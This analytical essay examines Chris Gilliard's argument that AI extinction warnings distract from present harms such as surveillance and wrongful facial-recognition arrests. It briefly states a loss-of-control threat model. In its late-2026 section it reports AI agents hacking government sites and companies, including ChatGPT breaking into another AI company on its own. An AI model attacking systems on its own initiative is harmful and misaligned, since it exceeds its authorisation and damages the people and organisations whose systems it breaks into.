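# Chris Gilliard's argument that existential-risk narratives distract from present AI harms

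## Gilliard's work on surveillance and the extinction warnings of 2023

Chris Gilliard is an American writer and scholar of surveillance who spent much of his career teaching writing at a community college near Detroit. He studies how cameras, trackers and filtering software affect the people they are used against, and he thinks many of these products should not exist. In the public dispute over artificial intelligence (AI), he belongs with critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender. They are associated with the argument that AI is already hurting people through wrongful arrests, discrimination and constant monitoring, and that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from this damage and make AI companies' products seem more powerful than they are.

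Warnings that AI could cause human extinction are older than ChatGPT, but two open letters brought them to a mass audience in the spring of 2023. By then Gilliard had been writing about technology for about seven years, and very little of that work was about chatbots.

### A filter on a campus network

Gilliard grew up Black in Detroit in the 1970s and 1980s. He told Navaroli (2025), in *Through to Thriving*, that as a child he would hear drivers lock their car doors as he walked down the street. The drivers, he said, were always people passing through rather than neighbours. The city had recently disbanded STRESS (Stop the Robberies, Enjoy Safe Streets), a police unit that by his count killed 13 people, 12 of them Black. He later earned a doctorate in rhetoric and composition at Purdue University and taught English at Macomb Community College, according to Deadline Detroit, which summarised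 a *Washington Post* profile of him in 2021. In a talk at the University of Virginia's law school, he said he taught ten courses a year while writing his magazine articles.

Gilliard turned to surveillance as a subject because of the internet filter at the college where he taught. Many of his students had no internet at home or worked several jobs, so they could do their research only on campus, where the filter got in the way. Such filters let through a fair amount of what they are meant to stop, and they also block material nobody intended them to. Gilliard's examples are parts of the Bible, a poem by June Jordan and Jimmy Carter's *Playboy* interview. He started a campaign to make the college reverse the policy.

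In a 2016 essay, Gilliard and Hugh Culik, a fellow community college professor, described a student they call Nina, who wants to write a paper on revenge porn. She searches on a campus computer and gets pages about a television drama called *Revenge*. She reasonably concludes that there isn't much on the topic and picks another. In the 1990s a school library's filter might at least have set off a buzzer, but Nina has no way of knowing that anything is missing, which bothered the two teachers most.

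They call what happened to her digital redlining. The word "redlining" comes from American housing. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal body, drew maps of large cities, colour-coded by race, to mark where loans would be available. Detroit still has a six-foot wall from that era, the Birwood Wall, built to divide a white neighbourhood from a Black one. Gilliard gives his fullest definition of the digital version in *Pedagogy and the Logic of Platforms*, a 2017 column for EDUCAUSE Review. It covers any technological policy, practice, teaching method or investment decision that helps to "enforce class boundaries and discriminate against specific groups". He distinguishes this from the digital divide, which is the unequal access that redlining brings about. He popularised the term but says he didn't invent it; he thinks Jathan Sadowski and Astra Taylor used it in print before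 him.

Gilliard and Culik read 109 acceptable-use policies, the rules a college sets for its network, and interviewed information officers at several types of institution. The more research a college did, the more its policy treated the network as a shared environment with many stakeholders, while colleges that concentrated on job training treated it as a channel for material the school had already chosen. The survey supports this pattern only loosely, because the essay gives no figures by type of college and a written policy is weak evidence of what a filter actually blocks. Still, it established the method Gilliard has used since: he identifies the decision behind a technology, then asks who made it and whom it affects.

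His audience grew, mostly through Twitter. He was an early critic of Ring, the video doorbell company that Amazon bought in 2018, and in 2019 he testified to the House Financial Services Committee on how algorithms in banking can reinforce old discrimination. He was in the first cohort of Just Tech fellows, from 2022 to 2024, and the fellowship let him read and write without teaching his ten courses. *Chris Gilliard*, the Social Science Research Council's page on him, describes his project as a taxonomy of new surveillance technologies and the risks they carry for marginalised communities.

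He and the sociologist Joan Donovan now direct the Critical Internet Studies Institute, a small organisation funded by charitable donations. His part of the institute is the Luxury Surveillance Lab, named after *Luxury Surveillance*, an essay he wrote with the scholar David Golumbia for Real Life about tracking that some people buy as a treat and others have forced on them. A book with the same title is under contract to MIT Press and seems to be late, since the institute's *Mission and Vision* still listed it in November 2026 as forthcoming "in 2025".

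### Rejecting a technology instead of improving it

Gilliard accepts the label abolitionist, by which he means, he told Navaroli, that "many of these technologies should not exist" and that people should refuse them in every way open to them. He said at UVA Law that some things are "best smashed into bits". Most discussion of technology policy, by contrast, is about how to make products already on sale less harmful. He likes to cite an Amazon engineer who wrote, in an open letter to the company's founder, that the Ring doorbell is incompatible with a free society. If the engineer is right, better privacy settings would not make the doorbell acceptable.

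His favourite analogy for this is a restaurant. If he opened one and began poisoning customers with a new substance that he claimed was edible, the authorities would shut him down. Nobody would call it progress if he came back with a recipe that "now poisons 20% fewer people". He says we constantly accept that offer with technology.

Gilliard describes a pattern in which companies release a product, harm follows, and the public is told that the product is here to stay and everyone must adapt. He calls this attitude the "Borg complex", a term he borrows from the writer L. M. Sacasas, after the *Star Trek* villains who tell their victims that resistance is futile. He replies that governments have long banned or severely restricted substances and behaviours, and could do so again. He adds that the harms are seldom a surprise. Critics told Apple that stalkers would use its coin-sized location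 trackers, but Apple sold them anyway. Stalkers did use them, and Gilliard deliberately avoids calling this *misuse*.

The restaurant comparison assumes that the technology, like poisoned food, has no benefits. Plenty of medicines also poison some of the people who take them, and a version that poisons 20% fewer is a real improvement. So the comparison fits only technologies with almost no benefits, and that has to be shown case by case. Gilliard thinks it is true of the doorbells, since he knows of no empirical evidence that they make anyone safer. He dismisses other cases more quickly. When people tell him they have found a good use for Meta's camera glasses, he answers that you can use an AK as a doorstop, but that's not what it's for. That answer might not persuade a blind person who uses the glasses to read street signs.

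In practice he is less absolute than the word abolitionist suggests. He does not object to tracking the spread of a disease. In his view, someone who badly wants a camera at home can have one if it records to a box in the basement rather than to Amazon and the police. He says a fitness tracker that didn't share its data would be "nice". He makes no such exceptions for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, sound or code. He says he has never opened ChatGPT and never will, and he stands by Golumbia's essay *ChatGPT Should Not Exist*, published soon after ChatGPT's release. He also likes Bender's comparison with plastic, which is that we should avoid generative AI where we can, as we should have done with plastic.

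### The two letters of 2023

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second kind includes futures where people survive but never recover, for instance under a permanent tyranny. Pandemics and nuclear war are the usual examples of existential risks. People who add AI to the list mostly have one of two scenarios in mind. In the first, developers build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, the systems pursue goals nobody intended, and people notice too late to switch them off. In the second, the systems follow instructions, and someone uses them to help design a pathogen.

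The first letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, then about a week old, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. A week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also signed, and the total eventually reached 31,810.

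"Pause Giant AI Experiments" is only half about extinction, though people remember it as an extinction letter. Two of its four questions are about propaganda and lost jobs, and the other two are about "nonhuman minds" that might replace us and about losing control of civilisation. Its requests to governments are similarly mixed. They include new regulators and oversight of very large computing clusters, but also watermarks for synthetic media and legal liability for harm that AI causes, both of which someone worried only about the present could support.

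To show that a halt was possible, the institute pointed out that society had stopped other technologies before, including human cloning. This is very nearly Gilliard's own appeal to the history of bans. But an abolitionist of his kind wants to start with products already on the market, and Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the date on the letter, explained that the organisers were not asking for a ban on those. During the pause, police could go on using face recognition, doorbell cameras could keep recording, and ChatGPT could stay online.

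The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the other letter, the single-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agree that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. They do not ask for a pause, a law or a new agency, so someone could sign it while wanting a treaty, a licensing scheme or simply more money for research.

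This breadth must have helped attract signatures. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, head the list. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did senior people at Microsoft. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes one large absence, the leaders of Meta. The list is odd because so many of the people warning about the technology were building it, and critics quickly pointed this out. But many other signatories had no obvious stake in selling AI, such as the climate writer Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and Angela Kane, formerly the United Nations' representative for disarmament.

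The organisers gave two reasons for being so brief. They thought people found it hard to voice worries about the most severe risks, and they wanted to open up discussion. They also wanted to create "common knowledge" among experts, so that those who privately held such worries would learn how many others did, and would know that the others knew it too. Neither reason involves ranking extinction above present harms, and the center's press release called it "crucial" to address the damage people were already feeling. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned misinformation and malicious use. However, the sentence that people signed, which is what most of the public saw, includes none of this.

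In an October 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice proposed AI licensing as an answer to "both present harms and emerging threats". In a 2025 letter, the institute went much further than a pause and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. More than 134,000 people have signed the 2025 letter.

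### Two groups of researchers and three claims

The dispute over these letters is often described as one between AI ethics and AI safety, which are loose names for two groups of researchers. Some people could belong to either. AI ethics researchers work mainly on present harms. They measure whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes on dark-skinned women, or ask whose writing went into a language model and what the people who cleaned it up were paid. They can point to people whom a system has already hurt, and they tend to distrust forecasts that nobody can check. AI safety researchers work mainly on severe risks from more capable systems. They try to make models pursue the goals their developers intended, and they test models for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. They argue that some mistakes cannot be undone, so waiting for victims before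 acting would be reckless. The two groups know of each other's work. Bender and Gebru objected to the pause letter even though the Future of Life Institute had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, their 2021 paper on language models with two co-authors, in its notes. The citation appears directly above *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on how advanced AI could escape human control.

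Critics of the extinction warnings tend to make three claims together. The first is that talk of AI's immense power and danger serves the companies selling it, because it makes their products seem worth buying and perhaps suggests that only the makers can be trusted to manage them. The second is that the serious damage is the damage AI systems already do, and Gilliard puts surveillance and discrimination first. The third, usually called the distraction argument, is that attention is limited, so the hours that legislators, journalists and funders spend on extinction are hours lost to people whom AI is hurting now. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a company can profit from a warning that is correct, and a man whom the police arrest on a false face match has been wronged even if the warnings distracted nobody.

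## The claim that talk of AI's power and danger serves the companies selling it

Gilliard published his main essay on AI hype on 2 March 2023, about three weeks before the pause letter and almost three months before the Statement on AI Risk, so it can't be a reply to either. But the essay already complains about OpenAI's talk of future catastrophe, and it is the closest he has come in print to the argument other critics later made against the extinction warnings.

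This argument combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that companies gain when people talk about AI as immensely powerful and dangerous. The second is that the systems are weaker than that talk implies.

### "Challenging Tech's Imagined Future"

Gilliard (2023), in *Challenging Tech's Imagined Future*, starts from a remark by Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of race and technology. Benjamin holds that people fight over imagination. She says most people "are forced to live inside someone else's imagination", and the nightmares they endure come from an elite's dreams of efficiency, profit and social control. For instance, an employer may dream of a warehouse with no wasted seconds, and the packers then work against a timer.

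Gilliard applies this argument to ChatGPT, which was then about three months old. Journalists reported that it could pass law and business school exams, and that it would revolutionise or perhaps destroy medicine, teaching, screenwriting and law. He treats both the excited and the fearful predictions as part of one hype cycle, which he calls "magnificent". Microsoft put another $10 billion into OpenAI and built a chatbot into its Bing search engine. Google soon launched Bard, and Meta launched LLaMA. Meanwhile, critics pointed out that ChatGPT confidently stated falsehoods, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it might make up facts.

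Some reports called ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history, which Gilliard takes as a sign that the hype was working. The order of events fits his account, but people may also have signed up because a free program that drafts emails is useful, and he doesn't try to separate the effects of hype and usefulness.

He then says that we are being forced into the imagination of ChatGPT's makers and boosters, since ChatGPT itself "doesn't know, think, feel, or imagine". Altman had tweeted that such tools would make people more productive, smarter and more entertained, as well as healthier through "AI medical advisors for people who can't afford care". Gilliard argues that poor people would get a chatbot that makes frequent mistakes, and their children a "bullshit engine" for a tutor.

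Part of OpenAI's stated mission, Gilliard writes, is to prevent the existential threat that it believes artificial general intelligence (AGI) poses, a future of "misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Gilliard thinks Altman's tweets describe "exactly that kind of dystopia" for poor, disabled and marginalised people. He accuses the company of inconsistency, because it promises to save humanity from a disaster while planning something similar for the poorest people. He does not say that AGI is impossible, or that OpenAI made up the threat to raise money.

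The medical example is less clear-cut than Gilliard allows. Someone who cannot afford a doctor is choosing between a chatbot and nothing, and a chatbot that makes frequent mistakes might still be better than nothing. For his objection to hold, Gilliard would have to show that the advice does more harm than good, or that cheap chatbots give governments an excuse to leave doctors unaffordable. The second seems a real danger and would fit Benjamin's point well, but Gilliard doesn't spell it out.

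The last part of the essay discusses Altman's wish for ChatGPT to be neutral by default and adjustable for users who preferred a political slant. Gilliard compares this with Facebook's use of the word "community", which sounded pleasant, but white supremacists also found one another on the platform. If anyone can adjust ChatGPT's slant, fascists can too. So Gilliard plainly thought ChatGPT was dangerous, and he expected the danger to come from the people using it.

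### Doing OpenAI's promotion for it

In his talk at UVA Law, from about the same time, Gilliard was more annoyed with journalists and people on social media, who he thought should have known better, than with the makers of the hype. "OpenAI does not need our help hyping their technology", he said, and added that Sam Altman wasn't paying him. He said he would pull his hair out if he read one more essay whose author revealed that ChatGPT had written the first 500 words.

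He had made a related point in Slate. In *ChatGPT will lead colleges to increase student surveillance*, Gilliard and Rorabaugh (2023) imagine a classroom where one AI writes the lesson, another secretly does the homework and a third checks whether a human did it. They write that anyone who took the hype at face value might think this inevitable, but that it isn't. In both places, Gilliard criticizes people who repeat a company's story for free, which is different from accusing executives of frightening the public on purpose.

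At Virginia he also called ChatGPT "a super complex autocomplete" and, borrowing from other critics, something like a very competent bullshitter. A reader had asked it to grade the Slate essay. It gave a B-minus and recommended a five-paragraph theme, which offended him as a writing teacher. In the same answer, he worried that ChatGPT would make hate speech and misinformation far easier to produce. His low opinion of it never led him to think it harmless, since a machine that is bad at telling the truth can still be very good at filling the internet with rubbish.

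His later remarks are mostly about power. According to the notes for Audible's podcast *Artificial Intelligence, Abolition, and Luxury Surveillance*, he quoted the writer Rob Horning's line that generative AI is "a tool of power that masquerades as a tool of knowledge". In November 2025 he told Navaroli that the prevailing idea of innovation serves technology companies because it treats any limit on them as a loss to society. He was sceptical about AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and wondered whether they would "ever fully work". Gilliard does not appear to have commented publicly on the Statement on AI Risk or any later extinction warning.

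### How a warning could be good business

Some critics think AI companies advertise their products by saying that the technology might kill everyone. This is an odd way to advertise, and the critics offer several explanations for it, some better than others.

One argument is that calling AI dangerous implies that it is powerful, and investors pay for power. *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the promise of transformative AI as central to the companies' pitch for investment. It cites a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article on a scientist who had left OpenAI the year before and whose start-up was already worth $30 billion. The start-up's name, Safe Superintelligence, advertises both the power and the danger of the technology.

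Another explanation is that warnings about AI help industry leaders keep control. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan published a reply to the Statement on the day it came out. Their *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who used it to gather wealth and power, and that the industry leaders who signed the Statement were best placed to do that. It also argues that the rules those leaders proposed against rogue AI would entrench them further. They warn against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". They don't explain how the entrenchment would work, but one possibility is that a government requires safety tests so expensive that small companies give up training large models, leaving the market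 to rich ones.

This argument does not require anyone to be lying. Lazar and colleagues accept that recent advances may have made a rogue AI more likely, but they also question the signatories' sincerity. They argue that if the signatories think existing systems or their immediate successors could wipe us out, the signatories should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories think the danger is further off, Lazar and colleagues argue, other risks are more urgent.

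The dilemma overlooks a third possibility. An executive might believe that the next few models are dangerous and also that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival. That belief is suspiciously convenient for someone who wants to carry on, but people do get stuck in races they would prefer nobody to run. The Statement did not ask for regulation, so the charge of entrenchment has to rest on what the executives proposed elsewhere.

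An essay in Undark offers a simpler motive for AI companies to warn about their own technology. Calling attention to a hypothetical threat costs them much less than fixing the errors and biases in what they already sell.

The boldest version of this claim came from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, begins with a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where cigarette executives agreed to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. He argues that AI companies have a new method. They talk about enormous future harms so that the present ones look small and only the makers seem fit to manage the technology. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in March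 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them then paused. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the Statement and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States.

That speech is Kayser-Bril's best evidence, because it shows a politician moving directly from extinction to self-regulation. It doesn't show that the companies planned the move, and he is fairly candid about this. He raises the possibility of a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza, but thinks it more likely that executives noticed the power of the story and pushed it. He adds that even the nuclear industry never tried such a trick and always played down its risks, which he takes as a sign of how cunning the AI companies are. It could equally suggest that companies usually lose business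 by telling people their product might destroy civilisation.

### Signatories with nothing to sell

Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* quotes Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, calling the Statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". That description is wrong for some of the signatories, such as a climate writer and a former UN disarmament official, who do not profit when OpenAI does. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff was more generous to the signatories as a group, writing to the magazine, "They mean well. Most of them," though he thought the executives were bluffing.

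This reply does not refute Lazar and colleagues, who claim only that the executives stand to gain. That could be true even if everyone else signed out of fear. But the companies cannot be the source of the worry if people without a stake share it. Some people with a stake have also given up that stake. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic that followed a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI. Millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss odds of catastrophe of 10%, 20% or more. Coxon was leaving Anthropic, so he is unlikely to have been promoting its products.

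The worry is also older than most of the companies. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* traces it to a 2014 warning from Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and others. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A cynic could still say that he was already preparing the market.

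The richest companies selling AI mostly played down its dangers, the opposite of what we would expect if fear sold AI. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was closer to hysterical than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. Altman grew more cheerful as OpenAI grew, and by November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct. The investment explanation therefore works badly for the largest companies and best for young laboratories, which had to persuade investors that a small organisation might build the most important technology in history.

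Even when a company warns about AI's dangers to help sell its products, the warning may be true. The company's financial interest is a reason to check the evidence independently or consult people who don't share that interest.

### The warnings as evidence against the companies

A company's warnings can also be used against it in court. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. In *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Swenson (2026) reports for the Associated Press that the plaintiffs rely on documented cyberattacks by AI systems and on the companies' own acknowledgments that their technology could someday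 destroy humanity. A company's lawyers would find it awkward to dismiss that fear as science fiction when its chief executive has expressed it.

The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post based on a copy of the complaint, they list five practices as unlawful, including building AGI and letting AI systems improve themselves. As of 13 November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. The suit shows that the warnings carry a legal risk, but it is not yet clear whether that risk outweighs whatever the companies gained in investment or influence.

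The plaintiffs object in particular that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products as "inevitable", "much less ones that could kill us all". Gilliard has made the same objection since 2023 to claims that chatbots and doorbells are inevitable. Public Citizen distrusts the companies but still takes the danger seriously. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of others warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks and asked for more government investment, the group responded with *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*. It called the companies hypocritical because they were fighting safeguards at the same time.

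### Autocomplete in late 2026

Whether the systems are weaker than the talk implies is a separate question, and Gilliard's 2023 comparison of them to autocomplete is now a poor guide to it. The comparison is a fair description of the mechanism. Autocomplete on a phone guesses the next word from the words before it, and a language model also produces text piece by piece, predicting each piece from what came before. But we can learn very little from this about what a language model can do.

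METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour, on tasks that were largely software, and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Although a model fails half the tasks at its horizon and software is only one kind of work, an hour of skilled programming is much more than finishing a text message. METR published the figure eight months before Gilliard told Navaroli he had doubts about agents.

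By late 2026 those doubts looked weaker still. Swenson reports that AI agents had recently hacked government websites and companies, and that in July OpenAI's ChatGPT broke into another AI company on its own. The steps in a break-in have to work on a real computer, so fluent nonsense doesn't get far. A few incidents don't show how often agents succeed or how much ordinary office work they could do, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies invented the power of their products.

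None of this applies to the medical example in Gilliard's essay, because patients can't check medical advice on the spot the way programmers can check code by running it. Neither the models' skill with computers nor the description of them as autocomplete shows whether Altman's AI medical advisors would be safe or dangerous for people who can't afford care. A trial could answer that question by comparing patients who used a chatbot with similar patients who saw nobody.

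## Surveillance and discrimination as the harms Gilliard puts first

Gilliard objects mostly to ordinary equipment, such as watches, doorbells, glasses and cameras on poles, some of which barely counts as AI. He groups these devices together because they collect information about people that others can use to influence or punish them. He thinks people overlook the damage because it falls first on those with the least power, and because buyers don't think of their own gadgets as surveillance.

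### The watch and the ankle monitor

Gilliard told Navaroli that an Apple Watch and an ankle monitor are "essentially the same technology". Both are trackers worn on a limb that send data to someone else's servers. He often jokes, as he did at UVA Law, that the watch collects a lot more data. An ankle monitor mainly tracks its wearer's location. He and Golumbia wrote in Real Life that a watch could also collect data such as heart readings, blood pressure and blood glucose. Parole officers would need a warrant to gather that much.

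They call the watch luxury surveillance, meaning surveillance that people pay for and regard as a benefit. The ankle monitor is imposed surveillance, which people wear as a condition of leaving jail or while they wait for an immigration hearing. They often have to pay for it too.

You can leave a watch in a drawer, while someone who cuts off an ankle monitor may go to jail, and Gilliard and Golumbia's two categories depend on this difference. Lefkowitz (2020) reports that Lauren Kilgour of Cornell University found that ankle monitors had hardly changed in 30 years while consumer trackers became smaller and sleeker. Kilgour suggests that the bulk, which makes a monitor hard to hide, may be part of the punishment. But the devices are also converging. One company sells corrections departments a tamperproof wristwatch that tracks location, heart rate and blood pressure.

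Some surveillance falls between the two categories. An employer may offer a bonus to staff who hand over health data through a "voluntary" wellness programme, but losing the bonus for refusing is much like being fined. Gilliard's newer examples are Amazon's camera glasses for its workers and the body cameras that Axon, a police supplier, sells for shop and hospital staff. He expects most of those workers won't be able to refuse.

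Gilliard thinks voluntary tracking makes compulsory tracking easier to impose. People buy trackers because they like them, so tracking starts to look normal and even desirable. An employer can then cite the devices' popularity as evidence of what staff want, and anyone who objects seems odd. This is plausible, but the essay supports it with examples, not data on whether people who wear trackers become more tolerant of monitoring.

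### From a stolen package to the police

Gilliard says the video doorbell began as a way for Amazon to cut its losses from packages stolen off porches. But the camera also records everyone who walks past. A friend of his in Beverly Hills bought one and was soon sending him clips of strangers, asking whether to call the police about someone who had lingered. Gilliard says the doorbell "immediately turned him into a cop". In his account, owners worry and so check the camera more often, which feels like staying safe and encourages them to buy more devices.

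In his other story, somebody egged Gilliard's car, and a neighbour with a doorbell camera offered to send the footage to the police. Gilliard declined and cleaned the car with white vinegar. He lives in an area with a large Muslim and Arab population, and he thought the culprit might well be a brown child, whom a police visit could harm far more than the eggs had harmed the car.

Nobody called the police in that story, so it shows how a doorbell could lead to harm but not how often it does. Gilliard accepts that some deliveries matter, such as medicine and baby formula. He suggests using a locker at the grocery store or asking a neighbour to look out for the package.

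### How a photo search becomes an arrest in Detroit

According to an opinion piece in Deadline Detroit, Detroit police have used facial recognition since 2017. They also have Project Green Light, a citywide camera network that Gilliard wrote about in *Caught in the Spotlight* for Urban Omnibus.

A search starts with a picture of a suspect, often a poor one from a security camera. Software compares it with a database of photos, such as driver's licences, and returns the faces that look most similar. Most or all of them belong to innocent people, and the culprit may not be in the database. An officer then picks a candidate and, in several known cases, puts that person's photo in a line-up for a witness. The other photos in the line-up look less like the suspect, so the witness tends to choose the candidate. The police now seem to have two pieces of evidence, but the witness's choice depends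 on the software match.

Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups like this. They work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several of the people arrested. Three of the cases on their list are from Detroit:

- Police arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019, although his tattooed arms distinguished him from the man in the picture.
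- They arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, after a search linked grainy footage of a theft to his driver's licence photo.
- They arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant and the suspect visibly was not.

Gilliard spoke at UVA Law about two Detroit cases. He said one of the men in those cases learned that facial recognition was involved only because an officer let slip that the computer must have been wrong.

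The software makes the first error, but it leads to an arrest only if the police fail to check it. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames Jacksonville officers for treating candidate matches as probable cause when they were only leads. Tom's Hardware's *Facial recognition is jailing the wrong people* cites a 2024 ACLU submission that found police had received explicit warnings against this in at least five of seven cases. Better software would therefore reduce these arrests but wouldn't stop them.

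Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024. Its officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant using only a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has a similar state law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned all police use of facial recognition, as Gilliard would like.

In June, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reported 15 known cases in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* had counted at least nine by March. The higher figure may be out of date, since Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, described a Jacksonville case in late September.

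Gilliard is guessing when he says there are dozens or even hundreds of cases we don't know about, but the ACLU's *The Untold Number of People Implicated in Crimes They Didn’t Commit* estimates that at least a quarter of the country's 18,000 police agencies have access to a facial recognition system, and suspects may never learn that one was used on them. A few hundred cases would still be a tiny share of American arrests, but each is a disaster for the person arrested. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail in Missouri.

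### Error rates by sex and skin colour

Most of the people in the known cases are Black, and uneven error rates are one likely reason. "Gender Shades", a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, made the problem famous, but it tested now-old software that classifies people by sex. The main source on face matching is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, whose *FRTE Demographics* separates two kinds of error. A false negative is a failure to connect two photos of the same person, and a false positive, the kind that gets innocent people arrested, wrongly connects photos of two different people.

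In NIST's 2019 tests, according to Privacy SOS, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black women as for white men. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports more recent figures, in which false positive rates are often more than 100 times higher for the group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest. Many algorithms do better on lighter skin than darker, and on men than women. But the absolute differences are often under 1%, and many algorithms correctly match 98% to 99% of people in every group when set to limit false matches to 0.03%.

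Each side can cite the findings it prefers. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong*, from a think tank friendly to the technology, pointed out in 2020 that the best algorithms falsely matched Black men, Asian men and white women at most three times in 10,000 comparisons, compared with once for white men. The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021), which the trade group updated in July 2026, also argues that critics exaggerate the errors.

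These rates are very low for unlocking a phone, which involves one comparison, but a police search may involve a million. At one false match in 10,000, such a search would wrongly match about 100 people, and at three in 10,000, about 300. These are rough estimates, because police systems use different settings and officers look mainly at the top matches. But they help explain how the same technology could be about 99% accurate in a laboratory and, as Detroit's police chief admitted, wrong up to 96% of the time.

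Police may not be using the best algorithms either. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes a test in which a British government laboratory found higher error rates for women, older people and people with darker skin.

Gilliard would object to a surveillance system even if it were perfectly accurate. In Carnegie Council's *Surveillance Tech's Infinite Loop of Harms, with Chris Gilliard* (2022), he asks who a technology will harm "whether the thing is accurate or not". He thinks people should be able to worship, protest or see a doctor without the police being able to identify them, and more accurate software makes that harder.

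### Generative AI as surveillance

By November 2025 Gilliard was applying the same argument to generative AI, which he thinks people rarely recognise as surveillance. He told Navaroli that the bargain technology companies offer has changed. In the older version, a company gave you a service and you let it watch you a little. Gilliard says this was always a lie, because companies were watching far more than people knew. Data brokers, for example, have sorted people into categories such as parents whose child has just died of cancer.

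In the newer version of the bargain, "the surveillance is the benefit". A device watches you sleep and listens to you talk to your partner, and the company promises that this will help you optimise your life. Under the older bargain, a customer could at least ask to pay for the service and keep the data, but that request makes no sense when the customer is buying the surveillance itself.

Generative AI could also remove an accidental limit on surveillance. Police body cameras have recorded untold hours of footage that no one has watched, because paying people to watch it would cost too much. Software could go through all of it. Gilliard isn't sure that such software or AI agents will work as promised, but he says that if agents did work, the extent of their surveillance would be "unprecedented". An agent that arranges your week needs to see your calendar, your messages and probably your bank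 card. This part of his case therefore doesn't depend on AI being weak, and the progress of agents in 2026 makes it stronger.

### Licence-plate readers and Dallas's property scores

An automated licence-plate reader photographs passing cars and records their plates, so police can look up where a car has been. Caffier (2026), in *Trend Alert*, puts the number of these readers in the United States at 130,000. According to 404 Media's *Luxury Surveillance (With Chris Gilliard)*, Gilliard has studied Flock, which makes many of them. The 2026 cases here are not his examples.

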